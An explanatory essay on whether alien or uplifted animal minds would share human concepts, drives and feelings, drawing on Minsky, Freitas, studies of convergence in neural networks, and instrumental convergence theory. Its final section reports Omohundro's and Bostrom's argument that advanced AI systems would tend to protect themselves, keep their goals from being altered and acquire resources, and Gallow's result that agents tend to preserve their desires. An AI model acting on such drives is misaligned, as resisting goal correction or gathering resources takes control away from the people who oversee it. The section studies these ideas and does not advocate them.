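# Would Alien or Uplifted Minds Share Our Thoughts, Drives and Feelings?

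## What is assumed, and about which minds

Philosophers, biologists and astronomers have long asked how much an intelligent non-human mind would have in common with a human one. They mostly discuss two imagined cases, alien minds and uplifted animals. An alien mind is one that shares no ancestor with life on Earth. An uplifted animal is a nonhuman animal whose intelligence has been deliberately raised to about the human level. Nobody has met an alien or uplifted an animal, so every answer relies on what people know about existing animals, evolution, and what any creature must do to solve hard problems.

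An octopus has around 500 million neurons, according to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, about 500 times as many as a bee, and its nervous system mixes central with distributed control. Octopuses are cephalopods, as are squid and cuttlefish, and the last common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. Even so, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* lists tool use, navigation, problem solving and, in some octopuses, play among the things cephalopods do. If engineers raised an octopus to human intelligence and it learned to talk, they might assume that it can count, that it would rather not die, that a torn arm hurts it, that they can tell when it is frightened, and that its fright feels something like theirs. These are five separate assumptions, and some could be true while others are false.

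An alien that has built a radio telescope can shape materials and understands radio waves well enough to collect them. Döbler and Carbon (2024), in *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs*, argue that technology detectable from light years away also points to some degree of social life, since such work is far easier when individuals coordinate, divide tasks and pass on what they learn. But the biologist Ernst Mayr complained that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) equates intelligence with the ability to build a radio telescope. Döbler and Carbon partly accept the complaint, since SETI can only find beings whose activity leaves traces that humans recognise, and a species without such technology could exist and go unnoticed. So what holds for telescope builders need not hold for aliens in general, and nobody can tell from a telescope whether its builders feel pain.

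### Five kinds of common ground

Common ground here means whatever two minds share that would let each predict, understand or sympathise with the other. It divides into five claims, which ask for more and more:

1. Shared concepts: both minds have some notion of number, object, cause and goal.
2. Shared drives: both want some of the same things, such as energy, materials or safety.
3. Shared valence: for both, some states are good to be in and others bad, and similar events (an injury, say) bring on the bad ones. Valence is how good or bad a state is for the one who is in it.
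4. Readable emotion: each side can tell from the other's behaviour what state the other is in.
5. Similar experience: the states feel alike from the inside.

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky expected aliens to share many human concepts, but not necessarily human drives. He conceded that humans might be unable to sympathise with what a far more advanced species had come to find important, though the two species could still compare how much time and space a task takes up.

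Drives can occur without valence, as far as anyone can tell from outside. Biologists speak of the goals of bacteria and birch trees, and Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) point out in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that such talk need not presuppose consciousness. A forester can predict that a birch will grow towards the light, but it doesn't follow that shade is unpleasant for the birch.

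The invented animal in *Xenopsychology* (Freitas, 1984) is an example of valence without readable emotion. It can sense absolute humidity and air pressure, and an unfavourable change in the weather sets off a surge of hormones. It then burrows furiously, smears tree sap on its pelt, performs territorial ceremonies and mates with whoever is near. Human visitors might diagnose madness, lust, fear or anger, but they would be wrong. The animal is feeling "badweather", Freitas's name for an emotion with no human counterpart. The state is plausibly a bad one for the animal, but the visitors would not know that.

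Correctly identifying a mental state doesn't show what it is like to be in it, either. Minsky raised the old puzzle of two people who agree on which things are green, although one of them sees what the other would call blue. A keeper could likewise learn to recognise and relieve an uplifted octopus's distress without knowing how the distress feels.

The five claims are only loosely ordered, because the more demanding ones don't always presuppose the less demanding ones. A dog and its owner, for example, share valence and a fair amount of readable emotion but hardly any arithmetic.

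### Goals, feelings and kinds of likeness

The argument has to distinguish two kinds of drive. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. The telescope builders may want to hear from other species as a final goal, but they want metal and electrical power because the telescope needs them. A species with no curiosity about its neighbours might also want metal and power, for ends of its own. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. If the thesis is right, humans could predict much of what an alien does without caring about its final goals.

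For feelings, we also need to separate arousal, valence and nociception. Arousal is how strongly the body is activated, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. Terror and elation are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, so an observer who can see only that an animal is worked up can't tell whether its state is pleasant. Nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli by nerves, is a more basic process and may occur without any feeling. An octopus that jerks its arm away from a sharp edge has shown nociception, but it would take further evidence to show that the cut also felt bad to the octopus.

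Freitas borrowed from the psychologist Magda Arnold a three-step account of emotion that shows how outsiders can misread a creature's feelings. The creature perceives something and judges it good or bad, then enters an internal state of arousal, and then acts. Outsiders see the action and sometimes what provoked it. In the badweather case, humans miss the provocation because they have no comparable sense of humidity and pressure, so the behaviour seems to have no cause.

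Biologists distinguish two kinds of likeness between species. Homology is likeness inherited from a common ancestor, as with the arms of humans and chimpanzees. Convergence is likeness that evolved separately because similar problems favoured similar solutions. Cephalopod and vertebrate nervous systems are a traditional example of convergence, though Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Cephalopod Brains*, treat its extent as an open question. Similar abilities may also rest on quite different mechanisms. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper on what linguists can learn from language models, discusses the critic Resnik's example of sharks, which catch prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which do so by listening for echoes. A biologist who knew only that both animals catch fish, and assumed they used the same mechanism, would be wrong about one of them.

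A mind's substrate is the physical material and structure that realises it. The functional role of a mental state is what causes it and what it causes in turn. Injury causes pain, for instance, and pain leads the injured creature to guard the wound and avoid whatever inflicted it. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, use household objects to explain how substrate and function are related. A cup can be made of glass or ceramic but not of air, so the choice of material is fairly open but not entirely. How open it is depends on how precisely one describes the object. Many materials will do for a corkscrew, but very few for a corkscrew of moulded plastic in one exact shape. The same applies to feelings. Having a state that is bad for it requires much less of an alien than having a toothache exactly like a human one, and people who argue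 about alien pain often switch between the two.

The principle of charity is the rule that to interpret a speaker, one must take most of the speaker's beliefs to be true and reasonable. Anyone translating an alien message by this rule must therefore assume some likeness between the aliens' minds and ours.

### Where likeness could come from

A mind might resemble a human one because the two share ancestors, because similar selection pressures shaped them, because any agent must meet the same requirements to act rationally, or because someone deliberately copied the human pattern. Not all of these reasons apply to every kind of mind.

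| Source of likeness | Uplifted ape | Uplifted octopus | Alien | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common descent | Yes, recent | Yes, but very remote | No | No |
| Similar selection pressures | Yes, many | Some | Some, if it evolved; which ones is unknown | Not from natural selection |
| Demands of rational action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it pursues goals |
| Copying by design | Possibly, in part | Possibly, in part | No | Often |

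The first row matters most because an uplifted animal shares ancestry with us and an alien does not. An argument that relies on inherited nerves, hormones or facial muscles may therefore work for an ape, but it doesn't apply to an alien. Shared ancestry is also a matter of degree. Anything that octopuses and humans both inherited must have been present in a common ancestor more than 500 million years ago. Much of what is impressive in either brain evolved later and separately, so for many purposes an octopus is closer to an alien than to an ape.

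Selection pressures could make unrelated minds alike. According to Freitas, parental love benefits animals that are warm-blooded, have few offspring, bear them helpless, and have flexible minds that parents can teach. Apes meet all these conditions, while octopuses, which may lay a quarter of a million eggs at a time, fail several. An alien that raised a few helpless young might love them for the same evolutionary reasons that apes do. How often aliens live under such conditions is unknown.

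The demands of rational action are the only source that applies to all four, since any agent with goals has limited time and materials. Because these demands are so general, they are likely to explain less. They affect how an agent plans and what it needs to reach its goals, but it is much less obvious that they affect how anything feels to it.

Copying differs from the rest because it can produce the signs of a trait without the trait. Schwitzgebel and Pober call this mimicry. A mimic has a feature because it resembles a feature of something else, the model, and because an audience takes the model's feature as a sign of something further. Their simplest example is a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. When a person says the word, it normally indicates an intention to greet. The toy has no such intention, and says it because its designers knew how children would hear it. On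 their account, large language models are also mimics, since the first stage of training rewards only matching human text. They grant that a mimic may also have the real trait, and that later training complicates the picture, but a mimic's outward likeness alone does not justify inferring the trait. *You Can't Fight in Here!* calls language models aliens, which fits how strangely they work, but they are poor evidence about minds of independent origin because their likeness to people comes largely from people.

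Uplift would probably also involve some copying. The novelist David Brin, interviewed for Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, expected experimenters to tamper with the genes that make chimpanzee and human nervous systems develop differently. That would copy part of what builds a human brain, rather than only a sound, as the toy's makers did, so similar behaviour would be better evidence of similar inner workings. If an uplifter instead trained an animal to smile on cue, the smile would be no better evidence than the toy's sound.

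### How the question took shape

People speculated about the inhabitants of other worlds long before anyone treated alien psychology as a subject. Christiaan Huygens, in *Cosmotheoros* (1698), imagined extraterrestrial life as similar to life on Earth. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, finds the same assumption in most later ideas of alien life, including the irrigation canals that Percival Lowell thought he saw on Mars and H. G. Wells's Martian conquerors. One of the few exceptions is Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961), whose alien is a planet-spanning ocean.

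The subject's first name, *xenopsychology*, came from fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction (HDSF) traces the word to James Gunn's *The Listeners* (1972). In 1984 Robert Freitas used it as the title of an article in the magazine *Analog*. He argued from evolution that different worlds pose different survival problems and so should produce different psychologies. He also argued that no emotion is universal among intelligent beings, because neither survival nor intelligence requires one. His example of a clever animal almost without emotion was the octopus, a description that is now dated and fits badly with more recent research showing that octopuses play.

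Minsky's essay appeared the next year and was more hopeful. He argued that limits on space, time and materials would push any problem-solver towards some of the same ideas. Minsky and Freitas barely disagree about feelings, since Minsky didn't claim that aliens would share ours, but they do disagree about thought. Freitas called it unfounded, and possibly dangerous, to assume that aliens would reason by Aristotle's logic, which is one formal system among many.

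Uplift has a separate literary history. In Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), a scientist remakes animals by surgery. Pierre Boulle later wrote about intelligent apes, and Cordwainer Smith about animal-derived servants. Brin (2014) recalled that these earlier writers always assumed humans would abuse their creations. In the uplift novels that began with *Sundiver* in 1980, Brin instead imagines a tolerant society uplifting animals, with dolphins and chimpanzees that speak, vote and sit on councils. Brin has also proposed uplift as a remedy for cosmic loneliness, since humans could create others to talk to. Dvorsky (2006) moved the idea from fiction into ethics by arguing that humans may owe uplift to other animals.

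Academic interest in alien minds has come and gone. The psychologist John Baird concluded in 1987 that a psychology of aliens would have to wait for first contact. Albert Harrison and Alan Elms thought in 1990 that "disciplined speculation" could start without it. The recent revival dates from *Thinking ET* (Döbler and Raab, 2021), which called the field exopsychology and included in it the study of what humans believe about aliens. (Timothy Leary had used "exo-psychology" in the 1970s for an unrelated subject, chiefly human consciousness in outer space.) Exopsychologists want to map part of the space of possible minds, the set of all minds that could exist, of which human minds are a small part.

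Reasoning about alien minds always risks anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to a nonhuman without sufficient evidence. Döbler and Carbon don't think anyone can fully escape the human viewpoint, so they distinguish admissible from inadmissible ways of using it. It is admissible to ask what conditions made some human behaviour possible and whether those conditions could exist elsewhere. As an example of inadmissible use, they cite Michael Hart's 1975 argument. Hart expected at least one alien species to colonise the galaxy because humans have a history of colonisation, and he concluded from the absence of colonists that there are no aliens. Döbler and Carbon reply that human history shows only that such behaviour is possible, while Hart needed to show that it is probable.

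## Shared concepts: the argument from limited resources and simple ideas

Minsky's case for shared concepts is the kind of argument that Döbler and Carbon would allow, because it starts from conditions that aliens face too. Space, time and materials are limited everywhere, so Minsky concluded that every intelligence will represent objects, causes and goals. There are also fewer simple procedures than complicated ones, and from this he concluded that alien arithmetic will match ours exactly. If he is right, humans and aliens could hold a conversation, provided the aliens wanted to cooperate.

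### What limited resources demand

Minsky used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, such as those involved in building a spaceship. Speed matters here. Evolution took something like a trillion bird-years to develop flight, whereas people took hundreds of person-years. Coral animals build larger structures than the pyramids, but they never work out a new way to build, so Minsky didn't expect to talk to them.

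To work that fast, a problem-solver has to learn from experience. No two problems are exactly alike, so it needs a way to pick out the parts of a situation that recur, which Minsky calls objects. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion (2^50) possible combinations of them. A creature that stored every scene whole would never see the same thing twice, so it would learn nothing.

Recognising objects helps only if the creature can connect them with its own actions. On Minsky's account, "X caused Y" means that X is useful for predicting which actions will lead to Y. When many small influences add up, the number of combinations grows exponentially and prediction becomes infeasible. The only remedy Minsky saw was to divide the problem into parts whose effects stay mostly local. Goals then let the creature tell whether it is making progress, and so decide where to spend its time. His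 model was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. It replaces a serious problem with smaller ones, then does the same to each of those.

Minsky added one more requirement, the ability to treat a whole description as a single item inside another description, as speakers do with embedded clauses. A mind without this ability couldn't think about its own thoughts and, in Minsky's view, would lack general intelligence, however good its fixed skills were.

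Minsky argues that aliens would need too many resources to take in a scene whole, without dividing it into things. A hologram-like memory would be good at finding a copy of one picture inside another, but bad at finding two parts of a picture that stand in a given relation. Brains also use up food, so an animal does better to apply the same machinery to one part of a scene after another.

This argument rests on reasoning alone, with no experiments to support it. Minsky admitted that he couldn't prove that every problem-solver works this way, but he saw no alternative of comparable power. The argument also leaves open which objects an alien would recognise. A creature that found its way by smell might treat a drifting plume of scent as an object, while a human would notice only air. The creature would have objects in Minsky's sense, but a human could still struggle to learn what its words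 referred to.

### Why simple ideas come first

Minsky's sparseness principle makes the more exact prediction that if two fairly simple processes produce similar results, those results will tend to be identical. This is because there are few short sets of rules, although each may have endless consequences. If one detail in those consequences is changed, usually no short set of rules would produce the altered version.

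Minsky tried this out on Turing machines. A Turing machine, described by Alan Turing in 1936, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and for each combination of state and symbol, a rule sets what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For any computation an ordinary computer can carry out, there is a Turing machine that can do the same, so listing the machines in order, shortest rules first, lists all possible computations from the simplest up.

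With Daniel Bobrow, then a student, Minsky examined the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into a loop. The few that did something interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one. This is counting, so Minsky named them A-machines, after arithmetic. He judged that any process that resembled counting but wasn't counting would need far more complicated rules, and that a mind searching among simple processes would find many A-machines first.

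Arithmetic is just as rigid. Suppose that some aliens have all our numbers except 4, and count 1, 2, 3, 5, 6. Counting two steps on from 2 takes them to 5, so for them 2 plus 2 is 5. It also follows that 5, 7 and 9 are even, 5 plus 5 is 9, and 5 times 5 is 17. These results are all correct if we read their "5" as our 4, their "6" as our 5 and so on, so the aliens have only renamed the numbers.

Merging two numbers does more damage. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must be zero, and 4 plus 5 must be 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but a herder who counted six animals with this one would record zero. As a child, Minsky also spent days looking for a number system with a third sign besides plus and minus, and failed. He later noted that complex numbers have, in effect, four signs. They extend arithmetic, but anyone developing a number system would be unlikely to think of them first.

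Minsky's survey is limited evidence, because he reported it as an anecdote and a few thousand machines is a small sample. In one standard format with two symbols, there are 64 machines with a single working state, 20,736 with two and almost 17 million with three. The format matters too. Lengthening a string is easy on a tape, but a search through procedures for drawing shapes might find something else first. A theorem limits this worry by showing that the length of the shortest description of anything differs between two general-purpose formats by at most a fixed amount. But for rules as short as those Minsky examined, that amount could be enough to change the order in which a search finds them.

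The renaming argument doesn't depend on the survey. Any creature that can count without limit has to agree with us about every sum, whatever its numerals look like. On the separate question of whether every clever creature counts, Minsky relies on a guess that evolution, like his survey, starts with simple combinations.

### From arithmetic to causes, goals and trade

Minsky worked out the sparseness argument only for arithmetic. He suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals were just as isolated, but he didn't show it, and for causes it looks doubtful. An engineer may call a worn part the cause of a crash, while a court names the person who skipped the inspection. Both notions of cause are useful, and they are similar but not identical, which shouldn't happen if cause were like number. Aliens who needed to predict the effects of their actions would have some notion of cause, but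 it might only resemble ours.

Minsky's evidence from language doesn't settle whether alien minds would share our concepts, because every human language comes from one species. People say "it will rain" although no "it" does the raining, and Minsky took this, perhaps rightly, as a sign that human brains have special machinery for finding causes.

The argument is stronger for the concept of a goal. Any planner must compare its current situation with the one it is trying to reach, whatever it wants. Whether different planners would all want resources is a separate question. The argument is weaker for trade. Minsky thought aliens would probably know about utility, a common scale for comparing benefits, and linear approximation, the assumption that twice the input gives about twice the output. He expected these to be enough to discuss commerce. But a lone forager could use both to decide how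 long to stay at a feeding site. A bargain also requires a second party, some idea of what belongs to whom, and a reason to expect the other side to deliver, none of which follows from the limits on a single mind's time and materials.

In 1960, the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language designed to be taught by radio to someone who shares no words with the sender. It begins with elementary mathematics and works up to social ideas, using miniature models of social and administrative situations. Minsky suspected that sparseness would support even these later stages. But he warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us because complex machinery in the brain controls our balance, and some aliens might find it astonishing. Promising and owning may feel easy for the same reason.

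Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, restates Minsky's argument and considers an objection based on Thomas Kuhn's idea of incommensurability. Kuhn held that rival scientific traditions can differ so deeply that they share no standard for settling disputes, and that the same word can mean different things in each, as "mass" does in Newton's and Einstein's mechanics. If human physicists can diverge this far within a few centuries, aliens with other senses and another history might diverge further. Lemarchand replies that SETI need only consider aliens who can build radio or laser transmitters, and that the practical demands of building them will have shaped the aliens' thinking enough for us to follow it.

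This supports shared know-how better than shared theory. Heinrich Hertz's apparatus produced and detected radio waves in the 1880s, even though physicists then believed that the waves travelled through an ether. Two species could likewise agree on how long an antenna should be but disagree about what a radio wave is.

Minsky was more cautious than some people who cite him, and called his arguments "very weak". He thought they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, while beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He also accepted that sparseness fails at some point, because complicated things have many variants. His view is strongest for counting and probably close to its weakest for social ideas.

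### Shared blind spots

The novelist R. Scott Bakker also argues from scarcity, but he predicts that aliens would share our confusions. Conscious Entities (2015), a blog on the philosophy of mind, summarises an early version of the argument. Humans evolved low-effort mental shortcuts for getting by in the world, not for examining themselves. When people turn these shortcuts on their own minds, they don't notice that most of the relevant information is missing, and they mistake the gaps for real features. On Bakker's view, our sense of being persons and agents, and much of what we believe about consciousness, comes from this shortage of information.

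Bakker's aliens, the Thespians, would have the same problem, because a brain complicated enough to do philosophy is also too complicated to keep full track of itself, and trying to do so would bring no evolutionary advantage. So the Thespians should have philosophers who wonder how a thought can be about anything, or how a physical thing can act freely. The journal version, *On Alien Philosophy* (2017), limits this claim to aliens whose cognitive biology has converged sufficiently with ours.

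Self-knowledge plausibly takes a lot of resources, but the claim that the features we seem to find in ourselves are artefacts is much more controversial. Someone who thinks consciousness is real and hard to explain would also expect conscious aliens to be puzzled by it, so we couldn't tell from a message from puzzled aliens which side was right.

Creatures can also be ignorant about themselves in different ways. One with a nervous system as distributed as an octopus's might not know which part of it had made a decision. Its philosophers might then worry about how many selves each of them contained, and take little interest in our problem of free will.

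### Do separately trained networks end up alike?

We can't test this on aliens, so the closest available test uses artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and convert each input into a long list of numbers called a representation. If two networks trained on different data for different purposes form similar representations, that is some evidence that the world, or the need to learn efficiently, pushes learners towards the same ideas.

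*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The individual numbers in one network can't be compared directly with those in another, so the researchers compared similarities instead. For each picture, they found the other pictures that one network represents as most similar to it, and measured how many of these were also among the most similar in a second network. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another.

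Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language networks, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They tested whether a picture's neighbours in the vision network matched its caption's neighbours in the language network. The better the language network was at predicting text, the better the match. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether to call that strong or weak. It means that, of ten neighbours per item, the two networks share only one or two on average. That is still more than chance would produce, which is about 0.01 in a set of 1,024 pairs, or somewhat more when researchers search for the best-matching layers.

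Their explanation is close to Minsky's. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose learners have fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to reach the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions. These are arguments about why networks would converge, and the alignment scores don't test them separately.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world of separate events, in which each kind of sensor records every event without loss. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs put together at random. It does this best when the similarity it assigns to observations a and b equals, up to a constant, log[P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))], which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Lossless sensors preserve those probabilities, so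 a network that learns from images and one that learns from words should arrive at the same similarities. This roughly works for colour. They derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in images and another from text, and both resembled the arrangement that human observers perceive.

The proof doesn't cover the information that real sensors lose. Huh and colleagues give belief in free speech as an example of something easy to describe in words but hard to photograph. They found that longer, more detailed captions improved the match with images, which suggests that missing information reduces agreement. This limit is what matters most for aliens, because an animal like Freitas's, which senses humidity and air pressure, has data that our eyes never supply.

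Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Wide networks, which use longer lists of numbers, look more alike by chance on several common measures. Deep networks have more layers to compare, so the best match between layers is higher even when there is no real similarity. To correct for both, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, ran the whole comparison again, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

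They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. On a global measure, which compares the whole pattern of similarities, the correlation between a language network's ability and its alignment with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that matched on all distances would also match on neighbours.

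Even the agreement on neighbours weakens when the networks have more items to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues used much larger collections of images and text. Each kind of network found a better nearest match for an item, but the two kinds often no longer chose the same one. A vision network and a language network might both put a beagle near other dogs but disagree about which of ten thousand dogs is most like it.

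In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied to the Aristotelian view by linking all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of connections and comparing which items were joined. Agreement on this global structure also rose with ability after correction, and weakened only when they required the distances to match too. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that about 88% of the shared connections join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global structure mostly repeats the local result.

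Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction by Gröger and colleagues, which can remove a trend because of how it handles the search for the best layers. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, a drop that Shi and colleagues could predict from features of the individual models. When the layer was fixed in advance, the global trend kept its direction. So convergence on neighbours is well supported at a coarse level, but convergence on a complete shared map is still an open question.

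Matching neighbourhoods don't guarantee a shared concept either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an old philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. Suppose something in a network responds to cats and also to small dogs in poor light. It might represent cats and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent cats-or-small-dogs-in-poor-light and make none. We can't tell which from a similarity score. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. Part of its objection is that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it.

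The larger problem for our question is that language models and vision networks both learn from human material. Even a vision network that never reads a word learns from photographs that people chose to take, mostly of things they care about. Huh and colleagues themselves note that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and tend to use the same hardware. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) hints at how much the shared text might matter. Related concepts clustered reliably in three of the four models tested, but true synonyms did so in only one. That pattern is more what we would expect if the networks had learned which words appear together than if they had all learned the same meanings.

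So some of the likeness between networks probably comes from copying, which makes the networks a weak stand-in for aliens. Their partial agreement supports Minsky only a little, though it would have counted against him if networks with this much human material in common had not agreed at all.

### Distinctions that humans have no concept for

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether a language model might represent and use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations. This goes beyond ordinary opacity, because researchers might know exactly where such a representation is in the model, when it is active and what happens when they alter it, and still be unable to say what it is about.

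They begin with a counting argument. A property of a model's internal states is any way of dividing those states into two groups. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many properties, but human language and mathematics have only countably many finite descriptions, so most properties have no description. An actual computer has finitely many states, but N states still have 2^N properties, nearly all of them too complicated to describe in practice.

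This argument is valid but doesn't establish much. The same count applies to a human brain, or to the positions of the air molecules in a room. Nearly all of the undescribed properties are arbitrary groupings that nothing uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and leave it to experiments to determine whether a trained model uses any of these properties.

One objection is that researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models. But most methods start from a human label, such as truthfulness or refusal, and look for something in the model that corresponds to it. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that familiar concepts turn up because people search for them, and compare the situation to Fermi's question about why we have seen no aliens. They propose looking first for internal structures that recur across many inputs, then altering them to check that the model's behaviour changes in a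 specific, repeatable way. Researchers would try to interpret the structures only after these tests. A candidate for an unfamiliar concept would be a structure that passes the tests even though every attempt to put it into words gives a poor or unstable result.

Their examples are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Expectation violation" roughly describes it, but the model might be tracking something more precise. Another is the midpoint between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A model's geometry contains that point, but it would matter only if the model used it systematically.

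People can make a distinction without being able to name it. They are bad at describing smells, for example, yet can tell many apart. Pierucci and colleagues cite a learned map of odours that preserves how similar the odours seem to people and also predicts how distantly related animals respond. Humans and other animals may therefore already use a structure that has no name in English.

If Minsky is right, true xeno-representations should be rare among simple ideas and more common among complicated ones, where many different solutions work about equally well. That would fit his admission that sparseness has limits. It would also mean that two alien minds could share an idea that we lack. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two separately trained models could converge on a distinction for which humans have no concept.

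## Shared drives from means–end reasoning

On Minsky's account, any planner must compare its situation with its goal, whatever that goal is. This leaves open whether different planners would want any of the same things as means to their goals. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced artificial systems would protect themselves, keep their goals from being altered, and acquire resources. In a talk on the same paper, he added that learning and self-improvement would lead almost every sufficiently powerful system to one particular architecture. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the idea of shared drives to intelligent agents in general.

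Both were writing about artificial intelligence, but their reasoning applies to any agent that has goals and is good at finding ways to achieve them. That makes it the most general argument for shared drives.

### Any goal, similar means

Bostrom begins with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and means–end reasoning. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who cares about future pain in the usual way, except when it will come on a Tuesday. Such a person may well be irrational, but could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allows for a few limits. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to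 be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

If the thesis is true, we can't infer from the intelligence of aliens that they are curious, kind or fond of music. Instrumental convergence would make them partly predictable again, because four kinds of instrumental goal seem useful for almost any end:

- Survival: an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
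- Keeping its goals: an agent that stops wanting something will probably stop working for it.
- Better thinking: an agent that reasons well and knows more makes better decisions.
- Resources: with the right technology, an agent can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Bostrom lists better technology as a goal of its own, for much the same reason.

Bostrom also gives exceptions to the thesis. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. People who decide to have a child often expect to value the child for its own sake, so they knowingly take on a new final goal. An agent might make promise-keeping a final goal so that others will trade with it. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, and a species that can't smelt ore gains little from owning it. The thesis therefore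 covers "a wide range" of goals and situations, and most of the dispute is about how wide that range is.

### Two doors

A small example shows how we could predict an agent's choice without knowing what it wants. Suppose the agent must go through door A, which leads to one outcome, or door B, which leads to a choice between two others. To represent our ignorance, we give each of the three outcomes a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. We draw each number independently between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

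Each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being the agent's favourite, and two of the three are behind door B, so B is the best choice with probability 2/3. B has this advantage because the agent can choose between its two outcomes later. If a coin toss decided between them instead, the agent would be as likely to prefer A as B.

Now suppose that going through B costs the agent an amount c, which we subtract from the utility of whatever it gets there. B is then best only if the better of its two outcomes beats A's by more than c. The better of two such random numbers has probability density 2m at the value m, and the chance that A's outcome falls below m − c is simply m − c. Adding this up over all values of m from c to 1 gives

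P(B is best) = ∫ 2m(m − c) dm = 1 − c − (1 − c³)/3.

With no cost, this is 2/3 again. With a cost of 0.2, it is about 0.47, so the bias towards B is gone. The break-even cost is about 0.17.

More options can make up for a cost, but only to a degree. If door B led to ten outcomes instead of two, the agent would still choose it about 71% of the time at a cost of 0.2. But the probability can never exceed 1 − c, however many outcomes we add, so a cost of half the scale removes the bias.

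The 2/3 figure holds for any way of drawing utilities that treats the three outcomes alike and rules out ties, but the figures that include a penalty for keeping options open depend on drawing utilities uniformly. So to predict what an unknown agent will do when that penalty is large, we need to know something about how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

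In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that something useful to have may not be rational to pursue, given what it takes to get it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. In stating the thesis, Bostrom moves from usefulness to pursuit. He starts with things that would raise an agent's chances of success and concludes that many agents are likely to pursue them.

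David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction with a bank robbery. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even without any risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with a single goal may also have good reason to leave resources alone. If it only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve its mind or gather materials would delay the delivery.

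One reply is that a far more intelligent agent would be able to get all these things with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. According to the orthogonality thesis, we can't infer those desires from its intelligence.

Gallow then tests the thesis with an imaginary agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia may care about how things turn out and about which choices led there. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds only three biases in more complicated choices.

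Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that two acts each lead to a known outcome and a third is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If we draw utilities as in the two-door example, the coin toss is best about 29% of the time and each of the other acts about 35%, because the average of two random numbers is less likely to be very high than a single random number.

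She also tends to preserve her desires, for the same reason the agent tends to choose door B. If she keeps her desires, she can later take whichever of two outcomes she prefers. If she changes them, her new desires will commit her to one. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, she is comparing the better of two possibilities with a single one, so she will prefer to keep her desires with probability 2/3.

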